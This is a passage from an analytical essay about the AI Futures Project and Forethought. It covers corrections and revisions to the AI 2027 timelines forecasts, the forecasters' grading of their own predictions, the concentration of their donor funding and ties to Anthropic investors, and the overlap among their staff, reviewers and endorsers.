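Neither argument shows that the doublings were already getting easier at 15 minutes. Lifland tested his intuitions by estimating how hard successive doublings would be, without looking at what his answers implied for the curve. He expected the effect to become large for tasks of weeks to months, and concluded that the formula was too steep for short tasks. He kept it because he couldn't find a better one that was equally simple. titotal also doubted that long tasks would get easier for AI, because AI learns from examples and there are far more worked examples of short jobs than of year-long ones. Despite these objections, Lifland and Kokotajlo now think they should have given the superexponential curve more than 45 per cent.

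titotal's remaining complaints were about presentation. For the benchmarks-and-gaps version, the group had shown a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves. Lifland and Kokotajlo said they had published those dates and their reasons, though not clearly enough. The group had also promoted a graph of AI's expected progress that didn't come from the model, and they later found that it contained a coding error of its own. They apologised for the error and agreed that they should have used or labelled the graph differently.

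### What the corrections changed

The group paid Johnson and titotal $500 each. With all their corrections and a few of the group's own, the simpler version's median, using Lifland's inputs, moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 per cent to about 30. Lifland and Kokotajlo describe such changes as normal in a young field. A 30 per cent chance is still high enough to worry about and supports their claim that 2027 was a serious possibility, but a reader of the original model would have thought a superhuman coder by the end of that year more likely than not.

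However, the scenario's 2027 date came from Kokotajlo's own median when the group began writing, not from the model. He had based that median on general arguments and a crude early version of benchmarks and gaps. The group had mostly finished the scenario before METR published its graph. The bugs therefore damage *AI 2027* less than they seem to, but the model also gave the story less support than its charts and code suggested.

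In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the model with its *AI Futures Model* (2025). The new model first estimates when AI will automate coding, then when it will match the best humans at research taste (the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them), and finally how fast it will improve itself after that. With Lifland's median inputs, it forecast a superhuman coder for December 2031. The simple version of the old model had forecast one for January 2027 on the superexponential curve and September 2028 on the exponential one.

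The group attributed the larger gap, about five years, to four changes. New estimates of the inputs, mainly those governing time horizons, added about one year. Slower growth in chips and staff added about another year, as did the limited supply of computing power for experiments, which was missing from the old model. The last two years came from a lower estimate of how much AI will speed up research before the superhuman coder arrives.

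Part of that last correction fixed an embarrassing mistake in the old model, which assumed that if AI doubled the speed of software research, software would keep improving twice as fast indefinitely, as though new ideas never got harder to find. The group writes that it hadn't noticed this assumption, though Thorstad had made the growing difficulty of finding ideas a central objection three years earlier.

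Takeoff is also slower in the new model. In the old one, each doubling of AI's contribution to research took about 30 per cent less time than the last. In the new model's median case, if only research taste improves, each doubling takes 20 per cent longer than the last. The group says openly that some of the inputs come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses. Kokotajlo wrote that he didn't trust the model that much on dates and trusted it even less on takeoff speed, but that he trusted no other single method more.

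### The forecasts in order

While the group was writing *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028. Scott Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* that they kept the story in 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely single year, and "because it would be annoying to change". The forecasts since then are hard to compare because the milestone has changed twice. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. This is slightly easier to achieve than a superhuman coder, and the group expects a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to come later than either.

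| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 |
| Winter 2025–26 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | SAR | About the end of 2028 | Later than Kokotajlo's |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 |

The winter dates were later mainly because the group had improved its model, and less because of new evidence about AI. In spring, new evidence accounted for much of the change. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites an improved version of METR's measure and strong results from new AI systems. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the time horizon that an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.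 That second change was a judgement about what METR's numbers mean and did not follow from any measurement.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead moved their dates only slightly, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes the three forecasters as "somewhat more confident". They had added two ways of estimating when the automated coder will arrive, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo was struck that the results agreed with those of the time-horizon method.

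The agreement was weaker evidence than it looked, because the same few people had chosen the inputs for all three methods. They acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. The inputs were also uncertain, as the programmer method shows. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the extra speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. Those estimates put the arrival of an automated coder in spring 2028. But his estimate of the current speed-up lay between the 1.04 to 1.2 times found by a METR study, which METR thought was too low, and the average of 4 times in a survey of Anthropic's staff. Starting from 4 gives autumn 2027, and starting from 1.04, which Kokotajlo regards as roughly a lower bound, gives spring 2030.

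### Sound updating or instability?

Forecasts should change when new evidence arrives. This group's dates moved later and then earlier, and it published its reasons each time. If a group's dates always moved in the same direction, readers could predict its next revision and would be right to distrust its current forecast.

But the changes were large compared with the time left. Kokotajlo's date for automating coding moved back by more than a year and then forward again, all within a year, when the event was forecast to be only a few years off. He and Lifland also stayed about two years apart through the first three forecasts in the table, although they shared a model and evidence. When a reader pointed out in August that their predictions weren't converging, Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning. Much of the gap must come from judgement that neither can fully put into the model.

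The model faced a harder test in November. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version had given a probability of under 4 per cent to an AI-driven speed-up as large as the one the group inferred from METR's report. A surprise like that is good evidence of a fault in the model, though it could also be chance. Lifland and colleagues treated it as evidence of a fault and listed possible explanations, but reached no strong conclusions about which was right.

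They then reused the same model, keeping only the simulations that matched METR's estimate. Those simulations had a median SAR date of February 2027, but they were among the most extreme from a model that had just failed for reasons the group didn't yet understand. Lifland and colleagues didn't rely on this result alone. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, and the filtered model gave later dates when they also required it to match a slower speed-up in May.

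A different forecaster might have attributed more of the surprise to the measurement. METR's range for the overall acceleration was wide, and a figure near the bottom of it would have been much closer to the model's prediction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, a post on his widely read AI blog, agreed that dates should move earlier but put the probability of an SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, and worried that some people were overreacting. He also thought forecasters should have made much of this change months before, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing their internal pace. On that view, the August revision was too small and the November one corrected it late.

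What the group knew at the time seems to justify the direction of each change. But it stated too narrow a range of uncertainty, and it was wrong to grow more confident in August. Anyone making plans would do better to prepare for the whole span of the group's recent medians, from 2027 to the early 2030s, than to adopt the newest one.

That is close to titotal's recommendation to avoid basing life decisions on such models and to choose plans that work under extreme uncertainty. Lifland replied that nobody can avoid the question. Someone deciding whether to go to law school makes a costly bet on the next few decades, and ignoring AI amounts to assuming that it will change slowly. He prefers a flawed model combined with judgement to judgement alone. Another reply to titotal, *The practical value of flawed models*, praised the technical work but called the philosophical conclusion much too confident.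 Lifland's argument is a good reason to give early dates some weight, but it doesn't help anyone choose between 2027 and 2032, a difference that would matter a great deal to a law student.

### Marking their own work

The group has also graded its own predictions. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) judged in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. By July, new data had raised the estimated pace to about 75 per cent.

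To get the number, they gave each measurable prediction a pace. A pace of 1 means events moved as fast as predicted, and 0.5 means they moved half as fast. They then grouped the predictions into categories and averaged the categories, which gave between 58 and 66 per cent depending on the type of average. Averaging the individual predictions instead gave a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84, but they considered this a worse guide.

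The results varied a lot. On SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI fixes real software problems, the scenario had scores rising from 72 per cent to 85 by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5, so AI made about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, ahead of the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025 rather than in June, as predicted. Coding time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the faulty graph that the group had shown the public.

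Other forecasters did no better on some of these questions. Respondents to a survey about AI in 2025 expected a score of 88 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81 per cent. They also underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half, so the revenue forecast in *AI 2027* was more accurate than theirs.

The obvious weakness is that the forecasters graded their own predictions. When they regraded the scenario in August and got 70 to 90 per cent, they dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, where they had done badly. They disclosed this, but it means that faster progress explains only part of the rise since February. Their largest error was about how many people would see AI as an important problem, and they wondered whether they had picked the wrong survey. Qualitative predictions are even easier to grade generously.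 The forecasters did mark some as misses, such as the prediction that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026. They also published the spreadsheet, so a critic can redo the calculation, and outside judges will decide some of the group's public bets.

Even stricter grading of the 2025 predictions would reveal little, because they cover the least unusual part of the scenario. Many people expected better test scores and higher revenue. *AI 2027* stands out for claiming that AI will soon do most AI research. The category closest to that claim, AI's effect on the speed of software research, was well behind schedule in both February and August. The group explained that it had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. In November, it estimated that AI's contribution to overall progress was five months ahead of the scenario. AI may have improved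 that quickly, but at least some of such a large change in three months probably comes from how poorly anyone can measure AI's contribution.

### Evidence that outsiders can't see

METR's report was the biggest reason for the November update. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help competitors. METR could still state its overall conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also warned that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

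Outsiders have to trust METR's judgement about evidence that METR itself found ambiguous. They have decent reasons to, since METR doesn't sell AI and in May it had criticised Anthropic's staff survey as weak evidence. A summary from outside experts with access is also better than a company's word. But titotal and Johnson found their bugs because they could run the code, and outsiders can't test redacted evidence that way. If METR misread what it saw, the mistake could carry over into the AI Futures Project's forecast dates.

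The group's earlier forecasts also used private material. In December 2025, Kokotajlo mentioned private information that pointed to earlier dates. The August inputs drew on an unpublished estimate from Ryan Greenblatt of how much AI speeds up research, and on unreleased tests of AI's research taste by P-Zero Research, a new organisation. Forecasters have good reason to use what they know, but when some of it is private, readers can't always tell which revisions they could have worked out themselves.

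### Borrowed models

The AI Futures Project and Forethought are less independent than they appear, so their agreement is less convincing than if they had reached the same conclusion separately. One of the methods in the AI Futures Project's November update is the toy model by Forethought's Davidson. That model can't count as evidence for a software intelligence explosion because it assumes one.

Before he co-founded Forethought, Davidson built a model of AI takeoff that inspired many of the choices in the AI Futures Project's work. With his original inputs, it predicted human-level AI around 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed, and with updated figures the same model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s. His original inputs made the forecast too late, which should reassure anyone who suspects that these researchers always guess too early. Davidson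 and Houlden, in turn, considered the AI Futures Project's estimates when deciding how much to assume AI would speed up software research.

Sharing models is normal in a small field and saves work, but a hidden assumption can then affect both groups' results, as the missing allowance for harder discoveries might have done if Davidson had copied it. Comparing the groups' results is more useful where their methods differ. Davidson and Houlden based their 60 per cent chance of accelerating progress on data about training efficiency. The AI Futures Project worked from estimates of research taste, and in its December 2025 model, improvements in taste alone kept speeding up progress in 38 per cent of simulations. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, because the lower one leaves out further gains from better coding.

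## Does their money come from too few people?

Funding, like borrowed models, could push both institutes towards the same answers. Both depend on donations, and if a few people supply most of the money, researchers may start to write with those people in mind. An institute could also close if one donor changed their mind. A further worry is that some of the largest donors in AI safety were early investors in the companies whose technology the institutes study.

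### What the institutes disclose

In late 2025, Forethought reported raising $5.2 million over twelve months from private donors and institutions, but did not name the main ones. Raising that amount again would cover either its baseline budget for 2026 of $4.1 million, enough for about 13 full-time posts, or its expansion budget of $5.1 million, enough for about 16. The money it already had would fund the baseline until mid-December 2026. It asked for $2.4 million to continue that plan until June 2027, or $3.9 million to expand as well.

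In spring 2025, the AI Futures Project needed $1.9 million to keep working through the end of 2026, or $4.7 million if it hired five more people. By September, it had received $1.44 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a grant process financed mainly by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn (AI Futures Project, 2025). Private donors had given another $3.05 million, bringing the total to $4.49 million, close to the higher figure. SFF also offered to match the next $500,000. The AI Futures Project says on its website that its money comes "primarily" from SFF and "a major individual donor", whom it doesn't name.

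Neither group's fundraising page has a newer total. An outsider can't tell whether Forethought got its $3.9 million, or who will pay either group's salaries in 2027. Forethought lists thirteen staff, about as many as the baseline would pay for, which is weak evidence that the expansion didn't happen in full.

### How concentrated is the field?

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is by far the largest funder of AI safety work. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The figures below are for AI safety only, in millions of dollars, and many are best guesses from public information.

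| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| SFF | 35 | 30 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Smaller funders | 29 | 50 |
| Total | 554 | 1,780 |

Coefficient Giving supplied 72 per cent of the 2025 total. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each funder's share and adding the results. A single funder would give a score of 1, and ten equal funders would give 0.1. The score for 2025 is about 0.54, slightly more concentrated than the 0.5 that two equal funders would give. Coefficient plans to give more than twice as much in 2026, but its share is expected to fall to 56 per cent and the score to about 0.38.

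Some of this money may be counted twice, since one funder sometimes gives through another, but probably not enough to change the overall picture. Funders listed separately can also share donors. Lightcone Commons, one of the smaller funds, is new and starts with money from Tallinn and Moskovitz, among others. Longview, by contrast, mainly advises wealthy donors, so its total combines the gifts of several people. Coefficient's figure leaves out any grants it doesn't publish.

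None of this measures the two institutes directly. SFF provided about a third of the money that the AI Futures Project reported in September 2025. If one person gave all the rest, the group's score would be 0.56, almost the same as the field's. The true score is presumably a little lower, because smaller donors also contributed. So the AI Futures Project depends on very few people, but Tallinn is the only one an outsider can identify. Outsiders can't calculate a score for Forethought.

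Coefficient's money still reaches their work indirectly, through research they rely on. Forethought's estimate of the returns to research effort starts from Epoch AI's data on computer vision. According to Epoch AI's *Funders*, which lists donations it has received of $70,000 or more, Coefficient has given it about $47.8 million since 2022. That is roughly 96 per cent of the total for donations with a listed amount. Nothing suggests that this funding affected the data.

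In Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), Jacob Davis argues more broadly that EA now mostly moves money among its own members. He points out that Coefficient put nearly $490 million of its roughly $840 million in 2025 grants into long-term and existential risk, mainly AI safety, and about $150 million into global health. He also thinks AI safety fails the movement's own tests for a good cause, because nobody has a workable technical plan for making AI safe and because a field that includes Anthropic, worth about $1.5 trillion, is not short of money.

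The argument about neglect doesn't apply to Forethought and the AI Futures Project. Anthropic's investors are paying for AI products, not for research on space governance or how to prevent a coup, and the two institutes probably spend less than $10 million a year between them. Most of their work isn't technical alignment research, so it could be worth doing even if Davis is right that alignment is stuck. His charge that the money supports a closed circle is more relevant, since both institutes recruit largely from networks close to EA.

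### How could donors distort the research?

The simplest fear is that researchers choose topics to suit their funders. In its *Position Paper*, the Berlin-based campaign group AlgorithmWatch argues that EA and longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in our decisions, attract outsized resources because they fit Silicon Valley's technological ambitions. A donor who wants to hear that AI will transform everything can look for people who already believe it instead of asking for that conclusion.

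The money seems to have let researchers at the two institutes do more of what they already wanted to do, rather than serving as a bribe. Kokotajlo was writing detailed AI scenarios in 2021, and Davidson was modelling takeoff before Forethought existed. Any harm falls on people with different views who never found a backer, and you can't measure it by reading the institutes' publications.

Both groups ask for money with few conditions. The AI Futures Project calls a donation a bet on its team rather than on any particular activity, and Forethought wants freedom to change its research topics. Those terms make it hard for a donor to dictate a conclusion, but the donor can still decline to give again, and researchers at an institute with about a year's money in hand know that.

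Self-censorship is even harder to detect, because the evidence would be the absence of a paper. The best available check is whether an institute publishes things that would cost its donors money or embarrass them. The AI Futures Project, discussed below, is a fairly good test case.

Concentrated money can also spread one person's mistake across a whole field. Counting donors is a poor way to measure this risk because donors copy each other. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind who also awards grants through the funding platform Manifund, asked Forethought to apply and then supported it. He explained on Forethought's Manifund page that he hadn't engaged much with its work and was relying on people he respected, and on favourable comments from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) and Longview. That's a sensible way for a busy person to give, and he was unusually open about it, but his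 grant added very little independent judgement. Coefficient and Longview have both recommended Forethought to donors in their networks, so several of its larger gifts may rest on the same two evaluations.

A funder's money can also disappear. Sam Bankman-Fried was one of EA's main backers until his cryptocurrency fraud came to light, and he is now serving a 25-year prison sentence. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) quotes the head of an animal charity who thinks effective altruists have since learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. The AI Futures Project still relies heavily on individual funders. On the September 2025 figures, losing SFF would have cost it about a third of its income, and losing the unnamed donor could have cost it up to two-thirds.

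### The Good Ventures decision

One donor's preferences have already affected Forethought's funding. Coefficient evaluated the institute, endorsed it and began recommending it to other donors. When a reader asked why Coefficient hadn't filled the funding gap with Good Ventures' money, Dalton replied that Coefficient was still keen, but had recently confirmed with Good Ventures that Forethought didn't fit the foundation's specific preferences at the time. He said he couldn't speak to the reasons. Nanda had also heard that Open Philanthropy couldn't fund Forethought directly, for reasons he didn't consider particularly important.

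An institute can therefore persuade the evaluators at Coefficient, the field's largest funder, and still get nothing from the family whose money they mostly distribute, because the family can veto grants. The family is entitled to do so, but a veto closes off a large part of the available funding to a new AI safety group.

Forethought survived without Good Ventures' money and was planning to hire at least three researchers. This is the best evidence against the claim that nobody in the field can work without Moskovitz and Tuna's approval. The $5.2 million Forethought raised makes that evidence look stronger than it is, because some of it probably came in before Forethought knew Good Ventures' answer. Dalton also worried that Forethought would soon find more good candidates than it could pay for. Forethought still had Coefficient's recommendation, which it mentions in its appeals to other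 donors, and a group with neither the money nor the recommendation might have closed before anyone heard of it.

The refusal doesn't seem to have made Forethought more cautious. Its plans for 2026 still included digital rights, the governance of space and deals with AI systems. Dalton explains that unusual work has to be funded mainly by private donors who are "highly-aligned" with it. Such donors might discourage caution by rewarding Forethought for staying unusual and losing interest if it took up more ordinary questions, such as those about procurement rules.

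### Fortunes from AI companies

Tallinn and Moskovitz both invested early in Anthropic. Tallinn stood to gain from the company's stock market listing, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. His policy has been to invest in start-ups and give the proceeds away. In an online exchange, *These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried*, he said this works badly if AI arrives very soon, because he can't easily sell the shares in time. He also argued that Anthropic would probably have found other investors without him, because well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money. Someone in the same exchange questioned whether the safety work he paid for had made up for the extra competition his investments encouraged.

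Pollard reports that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit from it personally. But if the nonprofit keeps the shares, the amount it can give away still depends on their value. Good Ventures doesn't fund Forethought, and neither Forethought nor the AI Futures Project has disclosed money from the couple. So the conflict of interest is clearest for the AI Futures Project, which relies on SFF and therefore on Tallinn.

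Much more of this money may be coming. Anthropic listed in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. At the offer price, the founders' promise to give away 80 per cent of their shares was worth $112 billion. *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity* (Faisal, 2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that a company fund might eventually give $80 billion, staff pledges $23 billion and Anthropic's matching gifts $53 billion. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring, and the share price fell 13 per cent on its second day. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* lists other ways the donations could fall short, including a burst bubble and employees choosing to spend the money on themselves.

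Even a tiny part of the estimated staff pledges would matter to groups this small. One-thousandth is $23 million, which would cover Forethought's expansion budget for four and a half years. One reason Nanda gave in late 2025 for spending his grant budget sooner was that Anthropic employees would probably have a lot to give later.

This alarms critics of EA. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, expects the listing to bring the movement billions of dollars. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, objects to newly rich people who believe they know better than everyone else where money should go. Giving was part of Anthropic's culture well before the listing. According to Stock (2026), in *Effective Altruism's big payday*, an interviewer once asked a candidate whether he would commit two-thirds of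 his equity to charity, and the candidate couldn't tell whether the job depended on his answer.

Connor Williams makes the objection most relevant to the two institutes in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (2026). He argues that effective altruism has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future over to AI, and that humanists should take the lead instead. His article appeared in *AI Frontiers*, which the Center for AI Safety publishes. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the center, has argued in the same magazine that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for the sake of a universe full of happy AIs. Because the publisher is a party to this dispute, Williams's article shouldn't count as a neutral outsider's verdict, though that is no reason to dismiss it.

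The financial half of the charge fits the AI Futures Project poorly. According to the group's own summary, *AI 2040: Plan A* would delay superintelligence, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. If governments did this, Anthropic's shareholders would lose much of what they had paid for. The plan would destroy the leading companies' advantage, whereas people often suspect that safety warnings are meant to win rules that protect those companies from competition. The group has since also called for an urgent pause.

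A critic could reply that backers lose nothing by proposing a treaty that is unlikely to happen, and that investors may not worry much about it. Tallinn also wants restrictions on AI, including speed limits, liability laws and off-switches, so when the group called for a delay, it was agreeing with his opinions while disregarding the value of his shares. The plan is good evidence that the group isn't protecting AI investments, but it is little evidence of whether the group would publish something Tallinn thought was wrong, such as a case for letting AI development continue without new restrictions.

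Williams's argument fits Forethought somewhat better. Forethought advises staff at AI companies, and its fundraising appeal includes praise from Joe Carlsmith, who left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic. Its theory of change depends partly on those companies listening, so researchers who want to keep advising them have a reason to be polite. Someone with Williams's views could also see Forethought's interest in digital rights and deals with AI systems as preparation for handing power to AI, but studying these questions doesn't commit it to doing that. Its work on coups also suggests that it isn't only trying to please AI companies, since that work puts them under suspicion as the people best placed to plant a secret loyalty in an AI system.

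Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, wrote the best-known recent defence, *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He argues that AI companies aren't inventing dangers to raise their share prices, because experts with no company ties are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. Company leaders also gave the same warnings before they had companies. This is a strong answer to the claim that the fear is a marketing trick, but it doesn't address the narrower worry that donors' shares might influence which remedies an institute recommends, or how bluntly it criticises a particular company.

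Relying on AI wealth also creates a timing problem. If AI disappoints, share prices will fall and the institutes may lose donors just when they most need to explain what they got wrong. Rapid progress would bring in more money when their work is most useful. Epoch AI sees this as an advantage and keeps part of its own money in AI and chip shares for that reason. This is sound financial planning, but a forecaster whose income rises with AI shares also has a small incentive to expect rapid progress. Even without the shares, urgency helps institutes raise money, since few donors hurry to prepare for something forty years away.

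### Would other money be better?

The usual advice is to find more donors. When the AI Futures Project was raising money in 2025, Austin Chen, who founded Manifund, made a small personal donation partly to diversify its funding, though he expected Open Philanthropy and SFF to provide most of what it needed. Small gifts like his help a little, as would several medium-sized donors who each read the research and formed their own view. A thousand Anthropic employees would bring the concentration score close to zero, but they would help less than a thousand unconnected donors because their gifts would all depend on one company's share price, and many of them might ask the same advisers where to give.

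An endowment would free researchers from having to please donors every year. At a withdrawal rate of 4 per cent a year, Forethought would need about $100 million to pay for its baseline budget forever. Donors have little reason to fund that if they think the decisive years are close. A fund of about $25 million, spent over five years, would suit Forethought's own forecasts much better. The donor would still choose which institute to fund but couldn't threaten to withdraw the money each year.

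Public money would bring in people from outside the current network to judge the work. CFG, a European think tank that began with money from two philanthropic foundations, is now also seeking grants from research agencies and public institutions. It won't take its primary funding from governments or companies, and it takes no money from political parties. These rules are sensible, but they wouldn't exclude a personal gift from an Anthropic employee. Government grants also tend to come slowly and favour established fields, and Forethought's subjects aren't established. A government also wouldn't be a neutral sponsor of research on how its own leaders might use AI to seize power.

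Disclosing donations costs much less than building an endowment, and either institute could start immediately. Epoch AI publishes the name, date and amount of nearly every large donation. It also lists its main contracts with companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and seeks full editorial independence when choosing partners. This hasn't made it less dependent on Coefficient, which gave it another $22.7 million in October 2026. But readers can see that dependence and take it into account, which they can't do with Forethought's private donors.

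Some donors have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as avoiding requests from other charities in the field. An institute can withhold a donor's name and still give readers most of the information they need. The AI Futures Project, for example, could say what share of its income its unnamed donor provides and whether that person owns a large stake in an AI company.

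## Are staff, reviewers and supporters drawn from too narrow a group?

The people who staff the two institutes, review their drafts and recommend them to donors often come from the same few organisations. The serious complaint is that people who trained in the same places, read the same forums and share moral assumptions are likely to overlook the same errors, and may then treat their agreement as evidence that they are right. A weaker complaint is about the institutes' links to EA, because those links would exist even if all their research were correct.

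A standard formula shows how much shared errors can cost. Suppose n people estimate the same quantity, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between any two people's errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Averaging all n estimates is then only as good as averaging this many independent ones:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between people's errors is 0.3, a hundred people's estimates give about as much information as 3.3 independent ones, and so do a thousand people's. Asking more people from the same circle therefore adds almost nothing, while asking one outsider whose errors are unrelated adds a lot. Nobody knows the correlation for researchers who study the intelligence explosion, so this calculation can't show how serious the problem is, but it does explain why a long list of reviewers may be less reassuring than it looks.

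### Where the staff worked before

Forethought has very close ties to EA. MacAskill co-founded the Centre for Effective Altruism, the careers adviser 80,000 Hours, the Global Priorities Institute and Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to charity, according to Forethought's *William MacAskill*. Dalton was executive director of the Centre for Effective Altruism and had earlier done research at the Future of Humanity Institute, according to The Org's *Max Dalton*. Davidson came from Open Philanthropy's Worldview Investigations team. A Forethought founder helped to start or worked for each of the three closed groups that Forethought names as its models.

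The AI Futures Project has closer ties to AI safety organisations than to EA itself. Kokotajlo left a philosophy doctorate to work at the research group AI Impacts, then the Center on Long-Term Risk, and then OpenAI. The AI Futures Project lists similar histories for most of his colleagues. Larsen did safety research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest groups in the field. Dean and Halstead both held fellowships at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and Nicole Sanna, the chief of staff, worked at EA Funds. Jonas Vollmer, who ran operations when *AI 2027* came out, had co-founded the Center on Long-Term Risk and also helped manage Macroscopic, one of the larger AI safety funders.

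Newcomers tend to enter the field through the same programmes. On the *AI 2027* website, Kokotajlo and colleagues advise readers who want to get involved to try a few training programmes, including MATS, which trains AI safety researchers and had trained Halstead. They also recommend fellowships at Horizon and the think tank RAND, which lead more towards government work.

Any small specialism draws on a somewhat narrow group. Very few people had studied an intelligence explosion before 2024, and most of them worked at organisations like these, so an institute that hired for experience would have had a similar staff. Some of these people have also done well on questions that outsiders set. Lifland, for example, ranks second on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting programme, so he can forecast subjects other than his own. But a good record on questions that resolve in months is limited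 evidence that someone can forecast a process nobody has seen.

### Who recommends Forethought?

Forethought's *Donate* page has four testimonials, from Kokotajlo; Zach Freitas-Groff, who handles AI grants at Longview Philanthropy; Joe Carlsmith, a former Open Philanthropy adviser now at Anthropic; and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. Longview recommends Forethought to its donors, Carlsmith worked on the same Open Philanthropy team as Davidson, and Kokotajlo writes that he would probably want to work at Forethought if he weren't running his own group.

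Carlsmith and Nanda both reviewed *AI 2027* before publication, so three of the four people recommending Forethought had either written or reviewed the other institute's best-known work. MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, both Forethought researchers, reviewed it too.

Forethought quotes Nanda, a senior scientist at Google DeepMind, as saying that it "does great work". In the same comment, posted on Forethought's Manifund page, he admitted that he hadn't engaged much with the research and called his support "less a personal endorsement based on an inside view". Forethought tells readers that the quotation is part of a longer comment, but anyone who doesn't look it up will still think that he has assessed the research, when he was mostly passing on other people's opinions. If some of those people are also among the other three Forethought quotes, it is presenting the same judgement twice.

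The testimonials on Forethought's donation page show only that people in the field think highly of it. Nobody expects a charity to print hostile reviews there, but donors would learn more from an economist who doubts the intelligence explosion yet found the work on coups useful.

### Who checks the research?

Forethought publishes on its own website and promotes its work through a newsletter and podcast. It produced more than 20 papers in its first year, and it lists no journal for any of the five works it highlights to donors. It relies on outside feedback and criticism among colleagues to catch mistakes.

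The AI Futures Project also published *AI 2027* on its own website. It says there that "hundreds of people" reviewed the text, although the front page says over 100. About 80 agreed to be named. They include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI; the economist Anton Korinek; and Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic about current AI. Ryan Greenblatt, Zvi Mowshowitz and Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, are also on the list. Steve Newman reviewed the draft and then published his objection about Amdahl's law, so the group was willing to show its work to people who might criticise it.

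The list doesn't show what the reviewers thought. Marcus's name shows that he commented, but not whether he agreed with anything or whether the group changed anything in response. At a journal, an editor chooses the reviewers and can refuse to publish until the authors have answered them. Here the authors chose the reviewers and decided which comments to act on, and nobody else could stop publication.

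The reviewers also missed the faults in the timelines model that Johnson and titotal found after its release. That counts against the review process, but not heavily, because most reviewers were probably reading the story, not the supplementary forecast that contained the faults, and journal reviewers don't always run an author's code either.

Journals would also be very slow for this kind of work. The AI Futures Project replaced its timelines model after eight months, so a journal might easily have published the old model after the group had abandoned it. Many of the institutes' critics avoid journals for similar reasons. titotal published online, and Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *AI as Normal Technology* for a symposium at Columbia University's Knight Institute. Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis*, however, was peer reviewed and published in *Philosophical Studies*. He wrote it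 at the Global Priorities Institute, which MacAskill co-founded, so at least one institution in this network funded a strong attack on the premise behind Forethought's current work.

Publishing outside reviewers' comments alongside a paper is faster than going through a journal and still lets readers see the disagreements. Open Philanthropy did this in 2021 for long reports by Davidson and Carlsmith. Either institute could do the same for its most important papers.

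### Shared moral assumptions

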